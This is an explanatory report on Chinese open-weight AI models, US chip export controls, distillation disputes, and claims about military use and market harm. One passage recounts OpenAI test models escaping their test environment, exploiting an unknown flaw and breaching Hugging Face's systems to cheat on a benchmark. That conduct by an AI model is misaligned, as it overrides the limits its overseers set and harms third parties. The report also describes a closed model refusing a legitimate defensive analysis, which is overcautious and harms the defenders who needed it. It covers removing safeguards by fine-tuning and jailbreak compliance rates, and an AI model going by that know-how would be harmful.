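# Chinese open-weight AI models and restricted chips: the evidence on military use and market stability

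## What the models are, and what would make their risks distinct

Developers of open-weight AI models let anyone download the weights, the trained numbers that determine what a model does. Since early 2025, Chinese companies have released many of the most capable open-weight models. Over the same period, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, but at least some of the Chinese models appear to have been trained on those chips. US officials and some analysts argue that such models could strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or help hackers, or unsettle financial markets. Critics reply that every open model carries the same risks, or that the risks are overstated. Much of the disagreement depends on what the models are compared with, so this section sets out the comparison before turning to the evidence.

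### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is in essence a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer first sets at random. During training, a large cluster of chips processes vast amounts of text, predicting each next word fragment (a "token") and adjusting the weights slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. Answering a single question with the finished model takes far less computing power ("compute") than training and leaves the weights unchanged. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the result of a very resource-intensive training process. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights gets that result without paying for the training.

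With a closed model, the model's weights stay on the developer's machines. A travel agency that wants help with its correspondence sends each customer's email to the developer's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and pays by the token. The Shanghai company MiniMax charges $0.80 per million input tokens for its newest model, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). The developer can monitor the requests, refuse some of them, suspend the agency's account or withdraw the model.

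Users can run an open-weight model on their own hardware without involving its developer. The Spanish technology site Xataka reported in *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* that the digital bank Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on the bank's own servers. The model's developer cannot read what those engineers type or switch the model off. Running a model independently costs money, because the largest Chinese models now have nearly three trillion weights, also called parameters, and need very powerful hardware, according to News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

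Chinese companies and officials usually call these releases "open source". In AI the phrase mostly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges. Developers commonly keep the training data and much of the code private, so outsiders can use and alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

Users often alter the models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. A hospital might fine-tune a model on several thousand old discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that by September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were built on Chinese models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. A small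 firm might give a leading model a hundred thousand mathematics problems and train its own model on the worked answers. The firm doesn't need the stronger model's weights, so it can also distil closed models.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. If someone asks a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's email account, the model may be trained to decline, a filter on the developer's server may block the request, or an employee may notice the same account asking repeatedly. Only the training is built into the model's weights, the file that people download. Özcan and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can undo this training by fine-tuning, with minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken it by accident while adapting a model for harmless purposes. The developer also cannot recall the file once people have copied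 it.

One response is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, says it did this with cybersecurity data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precaution, so by that measure it kept most of the ability.

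### The developers and their releases

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Six companies come up most often in the dispute:

- DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou
- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, which makes Qwen
- Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, which makes GLM
- MiniMax, which has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since early 2026
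- Tencent, the internet group, whose latest model is Hy4

Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Foreign attention came in January 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Its ability and low cost startled investors and set off a record one-day loss for the chipmaker Nvidia. R1's licence allowed nearly any use, modification or resale. DeepSeek released its next generation, V4, in April 2026. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it would release the weights on 27 July. Within a day, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to rank first there (The Wire China, 2026).

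Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, through its API on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. The licence is more restrictive than R1's but less restrictive than a commercial contract. Its main condition, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, is that a company with revenue above $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot before selling the model as a service.

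Chinese flagship models are no longer all open-weight. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents this break with earlier Qwen flagships as the day's main news. Alibaba still releases the weights of smaller Qwen models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in late November to paying subscribers only. It says it will release the weights once it has finished its safety work, but has given no date. Xataka suspects that Zhipu's motive is at least partly commercial. MiniMax unveiled M4 on 3 December and hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after internal and outside safety reviews. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the only one of these four recent flagships available for download in the first days of December 2026.

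### Which chips China may buy, and which it may rent

Restricted hardware means AI chips that need a US licence for export to China. Washington introduced the controls in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. Exporters may now get a licence for some of these chips but have almost no chance of getting one for others. People often loosely call both groups "banned chips".

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, set the dividing line in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). The rule uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak calculating speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Officials review an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Otherwise, they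 start from a presumption of denial. Nvidia's H200, from its Hopper generation, has a TPP of about 15,800 and qualifies for case-by-case review, as does the weaker H20. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify, nor do chips from Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation.

Even a qualifying chip can be exported only if the exporter's shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory tests the chips, and the buyer screens its own users. A US licence does not guarantee delivery either. Beijing, which wants its companies to use domestic processors, has limited imports of the H200, and about 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).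 On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the previous quarter.

US law barred Chinese companies from importing Blackwell chips, but until last month it appeared to let them rent time on the chips abroad. A company could, for example, sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia that owned some, send its training job there over the internet, and download the finished weights. Evidence that a model was trained on Blackwell chips therefore does not by itself establish that anyone smuggled them or broke the law.

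A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, targets this arrangement. A seller of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that the receiving data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 334 B200 chips or 758 H200s would exceed this threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but its text does not cover computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States.

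The legality of earlier rentals is still disputed. The Bureau maintains that a 2023 rule prohibited them all along, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's assertions about past deployments contestable.

Chinese chips, of which Huawei's Ascend processors are the best known, fall outside this system. MiniMax designed M4 to run efficiently on Ascend chips, but that doesn't show which chips it used for training. Other companies have trained models entirely on domestic hardware. Meituan, a delivery company, did so in June with LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and China Telecom did so with a smaller model, Xing4.1-Preview, on 8,192 Ascend chips, according to *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures* in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

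### Three comparisons

Warnings about these models bundle together at least three facts: the weights are public, the developer is Chinese, and the chips may have been restricted. A given danger might depend on any of these, or on none. Call a risk distinct if it would shrink under at least one of the following changes:

1. The developer keeps the same model closed.
2. An equally able open-weight model from another country takes its place.
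3. The developer trains the same model on unrestricted chips.

The distinct risk is the part that would disappear. It may be all of the danger or a sliver of it.

In one ordinary kind of fraud, someone sends text messages about an undelivered parcel, with a link that collects card details. A fraudster who has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model could use it to write the messages in ten languages and to reply to anyone who answers.

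Suppose first that the developer had kept the model closed. The fraudster would need an account, and the developer could notice thousands of near-identical parcel messages and close it. That would stop some of the fraud, but a patient fraudster could open new accounts or present the messages as templates for a courier's customer service desk. The reduction would depend on how closely the developer monitored its service, and a closed model that nobody monitored would offer little advantage over an open one. Recent releases come close to providing this comparison. For twelve days in October and November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's services, after which anyone could download the model.

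The second comparison keeps the weights public but changes the developer's country. If the fraudster instead downloads a model from the French developer Mistral, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the fraud goes on as before, because parcel messages don't require the best model. A harder task could give a different result if only the strongest open model could manage it and that model happened to be Chinese. But the difference would then come from China's lead among open models, which another country could take over, so it would be a mistake to count it as a risk of Chinese origin. The comparison does isolate any risk that depends on who the developer is, such as a hidden flaw planted at the request of the Chinese government.

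The third change would not affect the parcel fraud. If Moonshot had produced the same weights on Huawei chips, the model file and the text messages would be the same.

A defender of export controls will object that the developer could not have built the same model on unrestricted chips, or could have built it only a year later, and that the fraudster would have had to use something worse in the meantime. LongCat-2.0 and Xing4.1-Preview show that training without American chips is feasible, but not that it would have produced a model as strong as Kimi K3. The objection is serious, but it concerns how the chips affected the developer's speed and ability. Supporting it requires evidence about delay, and the use of Blackwell chips in a training run does not by itself provide that evidence.

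The parcel fraud is therefore distinct only under the first comparison, and to an uncertain degree. It could still be a large problem. A government that banned only Chinese models would leave most of it in place, because the fraudster would quickly switch to a downloadable French or American model.

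## The case that these models are a distinct danger

People who warn about Chinese open-weight models argue that Chinese laboratories have caught up by using American chips and copying American models, and that the resulting models now reach the PLA, hackers and the customers of American AI companies. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, makes the fullest version of this argument for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He concedes that any capable AI system without adequate safeguards poses some of these dangers, but he traces the most serious ones to the Chinese Communist Party, which he says leaves no firm line between company, state and army.

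### Four premises and their holders

At full strength, the argument has four premises:

1. American technology makes Chinese laboratories more capable. They train models on US-designed chips and distil US models, which spares them much of the cost of independent development.
2. The PLA draws on those laboratories, because commercial companies build China's best models and cannot refuse the state.
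3. Nobody can recall published weights, and the Chinese models have weak safeguards.
4. Cheap or free releases take revenue and investment from the American companies on which the US lead in AI rests.

Remler comes close to holding all four. Most of the others hold two or three, and some doubt parts of the rest.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made both claims in the first premise on 22 July 2026. He wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 and had used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, but gave no details of how the government knew about the distillation, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. The Chinese embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded", AsiaOne reported. Remler emphasizes distillation more than chips. He thinks the export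 controls have limited Chinese developers as intended, and that distillation lets them close gaps they lack the compute to close on their own.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, is more sceptical about copying. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its training method, and expects that ending illicit distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. A State Department cable from April, quoted by AsiaOne, described models built by covert distillation as matching the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, but without their full performance. If so, copying does more to make Chinese models cheap than to make them powerful, which supports the fourth premise more than the second.

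The second premise comes mainly from Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who studied thousands of the PLA's published procurement requests. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they argue that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models, and that the PLA is adopting those models, many of which were trained on US-designed chips. They conclude that slowing the laboratories by restricting compute will also slow the PLA. They say little about distillation, and they acknowledge that procurement documents cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

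Remler also cites China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, and military-civil fusion, a policy that aims to make commercial advances available to the army. He acknowledges that practical friction slows this down. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, has argued from the same premise. In a January letter reported by Lokmat Times (2026), he said that Nvidia had given technical help with a DeepSeek model that later appeared in PLA systems.

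On the third premise, Remler is mainly concerned about hacking, because US defenders can neither track nor cut off a model that runs on the attackers' own machines. He also accuses Chinese developers of systematically underinvesting in safeguards against hacking. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, cites a US government test in which R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for comparable American models. In an April memo quoted by CNN (2026), Kratsios connected this premise to the first, writing that distillation lets developers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models".

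The premise combines two facts: released models cannot be recalled, and these models have weak safeguards. The first would be equally true of a French open-weight model. The second could make Chinese models distinct, because safeguards depend on the developer. But weak safeguards would help a determined attacker little, since an attacker can also strip out strong ones, a process that *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes as quick and painless. They would be more useful to someone who types in a request and gives up if the model refuses.

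The fourth premise depends on how closed laboratories make money. They charge more per token than it costs to run the model, and use the difference to pay for research and training. A company that hosts downloaded weights doesn't have to pay for either. Palladium estimates that research and training can make up over half of the compute costs at major laboratories, so such a host could, other things being equal, cover its computing costs at less than half the price. As prices fall, the laboratories have less to spend on the next model, and the American lead shrinks.

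*China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that one complex task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5, though this compares a budget model with a flagship. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was cutting the price of one GPT-5.6 model by 80% and another by 20%, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned increase.

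Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a narrower objection, to theft. In a post that PC Watch reproduced, he wrote that the administration supports open-source AI but that "open source is not open season on American IP", and he raised the prospect of sanctions. In his July statement, Kratsios likewise endorsed open-weight models and legitimate distillation but condemned covert copying that undermines American research.

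Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House homeland security committee, wrote in an April letter to the software company Anysphere that cheap extraction was undercutting billions of dollars of American investment (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They also warned that the copied capabilities, repackaged without equivalent safeguards, could reach hostile states, terrorists and criminals.

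Fedasiuk holds the third and fourth premises. Semafor's account of the debate cites his four "baskets of risk," which do not include use by the PLA. Two of them are help for malicious actors and the displacement of American investment. The other two, flaws hidden in the models and the collection of users' data, are risks to the people who adopt the models.

### Arming the PLA, arming everyone else, harming US companies

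Speakers often merge several claims. In a July 2025 speech reported by LatestLY, Moolenaar said within a few sentences that DeepSeek used American models and chips, that it was giving away the results of American research, and that the US military needed to keep its advantage over the PLA. Just Security separates the economic and military claims, treating damage to the economic foundation of American leadership as one reason for government action and the flow of copied capabilities into Chinese military and intelligence systems as a more fundamental one.

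Three claims are in play, and each depends on a different premise.

| Claim | Premise it cannot do without | What US chips and distillation would add | What publishing the weights would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models arm China's military | The PLA draws on the laboratories (2) | Better models for the PLA, or the same ones sooner | A way to get a model without a contract |
| The models arm everyone else | Nobody can recall the weights, and safeguards are weak (3) | A more capable tool | The whole mechanism |
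| The models harm US companies | Cheap releases undercut them (4) | Theft on top of competition | Any host can sell the same model at close to running cost |

The first premise strengthens all three claims, which may be why people easily confuse them, but each claim could be true without it. The premise is meant to show that American chips or models made the danger worse, and so that the United States could reduce the danger by withholding them.

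The claim about military use doesn't depend on open weights. A PLA unit could buy a closed model from Alibaba under contract, and McFaul and Bresnick mention contracts and downloads as separate ways to get a model. If the developer kept the model closed, foreigners would lose access long before the PLA did.

The claim about users other than the PLA does not depend on whether the PLA is interested in language models. Remler lists the likely beneficiaries as hackers working for Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with criminal and terrorist organisations. He also argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, however far they trail the best American ones. That is sensible advice for anyone defending a power grid, who has to prepare for an attack whoever built the tool. But it cannot establish that Chinese models are a distinct risk, because an equally capable model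 from another country would be judged just as dangerous.

The claim about companies becomes a matter of national security only if lost revenue reduces American research enough for the country to lose its lead. Several people who make this claim propose competing American models as the remedy. Fedasiuk wants a competitive American model that is open-weight or comparably cheap. Garbarino and Moolenaar want stronger American open-weight alternatives, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). But a free American model as good as Kimi K3 would put much the same pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. These advocates therefore mainly fear that the world will come to depend on Chinese models, and the harm to particular companies is a poor measure of that risk.

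### Whether anyone intends to damage markets

Some writers allege that the harm is intentional. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, which its director Peter Burns published in 2026 without the site's standard editorial review, calls open-weight releases an economic weapon aimed at American AI. Burns gives three main reasons. Chinese state support, which includes cutting energy costs by up to half, means laboratories don't have to earn back their investment. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use or resell it forever. And the releases come during the American AI building boom, before investors have recovered their money.

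Burns anticipates the reply that new technologies always become cheap. He answers that a collapse in profit margins in 2032 would be a sign of a maturing industry, whereas a collapse now would strand trillions of dollars. This explains why the timing would hurt but doesn't show that anyone chose it. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) draws a looser parallel with industries in which, it says, Beijing subsidised producers and then flooded global markets. Palladium is more careful, and says that free release can look like a tactic to cripple a foreign industry if one models China as a single rational actor.

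Others have made a more specific allegation about share prices. In January 2025 Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, said that the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had published a false training cost of $5 million. The alleged aim, according to Benzinga's *Palmer Luckey Blasts Hysteria Over DeepSeek*, was to deter investment in American start-ups and to profit from short positions (bets that a share will fall) against companies such as Nvidia. Fox Business' *Tech mogul doubts DeepSeek claims, says US media fell for 'CCP propaganda'* reports his reasoning that DeepSeek had not disclosed the full costs of its models. That is a reason to distrust the figure, but not evidence of a short position. Minevich, in *Is Deepseek more an attack on Wall Street than an AI innovation?*, finds the timing of the launch dubious. GovCIO Media's *The DeepSeek Saga Analyzed as a Cognitive Weapon*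 describes how such an attack would work and says that China has learned from the episode "regardless of intent".

Chinese developers may have commercial motives for giving their models away. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They offer five explanations for free release, which may all apply: low training costs, prestige, undermining American rivals' revenue, subsidised capital, and demand for Chinese cloud services and hardware. Alibaba's chairman has said that free models bring the company more demand for computing. In 2024, before Moonshot made its Kimi models open-weight, its founder Yang Zhilin said that laggards might release their models "to stir things up". A year later he described his own company's decision as partly a way to find customers. Sharma (2026),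 in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, also sees a sales strategy, in which China gives away the weights and sells the technology around them.

Chinese companies very probably want to take business from American ones, as competitors generally do. The idea that the companies or the Chinese government schedule model releases to bring down share prices is speculation.

### What would have to be observed

The military claim would need evidence of working systems, since a procurement notice shows only what a unit wanted. If a PLA unit used Kimi K3 to summarise intercepted messages, that would be enough to show that a Chinese model helps China's military. The American contribution would matter only if the unit did the job better with K3 than it could with the best model trained on Huawei chips, and if Moonshot could not have built K3 as soon without American chips or the outputs of American models.

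The best evidence for the claim about everyone else would be attackers using a Chinese open-weight model to do something they could not have done with another country's open-weight model or a closed service. Tests could settle part of the question sooner. If Chinese and Western open-weight models comply with harmful requests equally often after an afternoon of fine-tuning, the Chinese models' weak safeguards make little difference to a serious attacker.

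Price cuts are only a first sign of harm to American companies, because sellers also lower prices when their own costs fall. Harm would mean that the companies' revenue and research spending were lower than they would have been without the Chinese releases, even if both were still growing. That harm would become a national danger only if it narrowed the American lead. Proving intent to damage markets would require different evidence, such as official instructions, internal messages, or trading records showing large short positions opened shortly before a release.

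## The case that the danger lies elsewhere or is overstated

Few critics of Remler's argument deny that a powerful model can do harm once anyone can download it. They disagree, with Remler and with one another, about where the harm comes from and how large it is. Many technology companies argue that open weights do more good than harm. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, takes the danger seriously but thinks a ban on Chinese open-weight models would not address it. Several journalists and China specialists think Washington has overestimated the models, or China's prospects. The Chinese government rejects the accusations outright.

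### Openness as a defence

On 24 July 2026, days after news that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. The letter never mentions China, and none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google, which sell such models, signed over the following weekend, and the list later grew to more than 200 signatories.

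The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. But they expect attackers to use advanced AI anyway, so they want defenders to have models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure.

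An incident earlier that month gave them an example. Models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hugging Face's staff asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion, but it refused because its safeguards classed the request as hacking. The staff then analysed the intrusion on their own machines with GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that a Chinese model had helped an American company respond to an attack by an American one.

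The episode is good evidence that the safeguards on closed models can hinder a defender at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence for open weights in general, since a closed developer could give vetted security teams a version that doesn't refuse. It also doesn't favour Chinese models in particular, because an American open-weight model as good as GLM-5.2 would have served Hugging Face equally well.

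The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, whose public code lets many people find and repair flaws. The comparison only partly holds. If a volunteer finds a security flaw in an open-source web browser, the project publishes a fix and most users install it. Researchers can also test an open-weight model for dangerous behaviour and publish a safer version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

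The letter's economic argument does not depend on its security argument. The signatories want organisations to be able to use a cheap model for routine work and expensive ones for hard problems, without being locked into one supplier. Foreign customers gained a reason to worry about suppliers in June, when the US administration effectively forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market for a time. A Brazilian insurer with a claims system built on Fable, for example, would have had to find a replacement, while a competitor running downloaded weights could have carried on. Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* quotes an observer who sees many governments turning to open-weight models because nobody can take the weights away again.

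In the Fortune article *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) doubts that principle explains much of the companies' enthusiasm. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and it needs new customers because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less. Replit builds a programming service on other companies' models, and its president said he would welcome price pressure from Chinese ones. OpenAI's motive is less obvious, since it earns its money from closed models, but Forlini suggests it fears a government that decides which models companies may offer.

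A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Replit's support is mild evidence that open models lower prices, because Replit expects to pay less. But the letter offers no data for the claim that open weights help defenders more than attackers.

### Capability and openness, whoever the developer is

On the day of the letter, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observed that Washington and Beijing had spent the week arguing about whose models people should use, although the more important news was what a model had done. Amodei made a fuller argument along these lines three days later in a post on Anthropic's website.

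Of the two dangers he distinguishes, he worries more that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the PLA and the Ministry of State Security.

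His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well make these dangers worse, but that it doesn't matter whether the models come from China. Forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

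Amodei asks for three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He calls chip controls the most direct way to stop China from overtaking the United States, because he believes China cannot build stronger models without American chips. He says distillation can bring Chinese laboratories within a few months of American ones but cannot put them ahead.

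Amodei therefore cares a good deal about which country has the strongest model, but he thinks a published model's country of origin makes little difference to what a stranger can do with it.

Amodei agrees with the July letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disputes its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and his main example is biology. A capable enough model might let someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, whereas defending a population against it would take years. The example is persuasive for biology but applies less to hacking, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Amodei would use tests before release to settle such questions.

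Anthropic has an obvious interest in this debate because it sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that his critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, accuse the company of using safety to defend its business. The chip controls and distillation curbs he favours would also help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese rivals. Just Security calls this an indirect way of eliminating its main open-source competitors. However, mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models too.

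The same article goes further than Amodei in arguing against judging models by nationality. It proposes that the United States test all capable models for risks in hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allow any that pass, including Chinese ones. A company that believes a rival stole its work could complain to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block infringing imports. The article argues that it would be protectionism in the name of safety to call Chinese open models too risky and American ones safe.

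This proposal has the same weakness as the ban it is meant to replace, because a criminal can download a model that failed an American test as easily as one that passed. Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons.

### Doubts about the size of the threat

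A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Reed Albergotti wrote in Semafor that the early technical verdict was "meh". The model was well behind the best closed ones at finding software flaws, and it used so many tokens that its apparent efficiency was misleading. He reasoned that if K3 was neither better nor cheaper in practice, it could hardly threaten American laboratories or national security. He argues that Chinese open-weight models tend to cause a stir with their benchmark results and then disappoint in use, because benchmarks, like take-home exams, are easy to cheat on. The Council on Foreign Relations also found K3 expensive to run, because it needs sophisticated chips, almost all of which come from American firms.

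Albergotti was judging one model in July, and Moonshot has since released a stronger one. He also expected that later models might be able to do serious damage once users had removed the safeguards. Because he thought a ban would be futile, he advised preparing for that now. Verdicts on open models from any side warrant caution. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* warns that many people who shape the American discussion have an incentive to downplay the best open models, and Interconnects itself signed the July letter.

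Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America (not the White House adviser of the same surname), argues in Semafor's summary that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, regardless of who made the model. An employee who pastes a contract into DeepSeek's app sends it to a server in China, and the German and Italian authorities acted against the app over such transfers. The Atlantic Council points out that a model running on the user's own hardware doesn't send data anywhere.

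Her argument greatly weakens the warning that the National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese developers to help the state. Beijing can order Moonshot to hand over its data, but that would not include data a bank processes on its own servers. Her argument does not rule out the state having a developer plant a flaw in the weights before release. A second article in Just Security adds that the line between sensitive and ordinary uses is unstable, because code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. If a model did write subtly flawed code, hosting the model on one's own server would offer no protection.

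Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, examined the fear of China in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. People in Washington told Qian that the United States could slow AI development more comfortably if it were further ahead, but none could say how far ahead would be enough. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet the belief that China is catching up or winning persists. Qian attributes this to anxiety, which leads people to mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

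The essay then takes apart several of China's supposed advantages:

- **Talent.** Prominent researchers such as Moonshot's Yang Zhilin have returned from the United States. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power is of little use without advanced chips.
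- **Data.** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries learn largely from the same Western internet. Progress also depends increasingly on specialised data for the later stages of training, and China's suppliers of such data are less developed than America's.

The talent figure leaves out researchers who never went abroad, and DeepSeek's success suggests that they matter. Otherwise, the essay makes a good case that none of these advantages will soon put China ahead of the United States. It does not address the risk that a criminal can use a published model to break into a hospital's network even if that model trails the leader by some months.

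Some sceptics of the American accusations think the Chinese models are strong. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that the narrow gap between K3 and the best American models is hard to explain by distillation alone, and he points to the talent and resources going into Chinese AI. On his reading, Chinese laboratories would remain strong competitors even if the distillation stopped.

### Beijing's position

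In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi (2026) urged countries to encourage open source and said that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI". Most of his new offers were of other kinds, such as 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. He also called for AI to be "secure and controllable" and objected to placing one country's security above that of others.

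Ten days later, after the American threat of sanctions, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* that the charge of theft had no factual basis and amounted to "AI hegemonism". The spokesperson argued that Washington was ignoring how soon the Chinese models had come out after the leading American ones, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. A September statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, called distillation a neutral, commonly used technique and said that Chinese open-source models were available to companies everywhere, including American companies.

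The ministry thus denies that Chinese companies stole anything while defending the practice at issue. It offered no evidence about how Moonshot trained K3, though Kratsios had not published his evidence either. The denial has some outside support from Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects. According to Just Security, he thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to K3's training. The July statement does not mention the alleged use of restricted chips or the PLA.

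Published weights are close to a public good, since one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else's and nobody can withdraw it. Amodei also calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But a country that builds on one version will usually want the next, and the developer can keep that one closed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 is built on a DeepSeek model and Singapore's Sea-Lion on Qwen, and describes this as a source of leverage for Beijing. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as an opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

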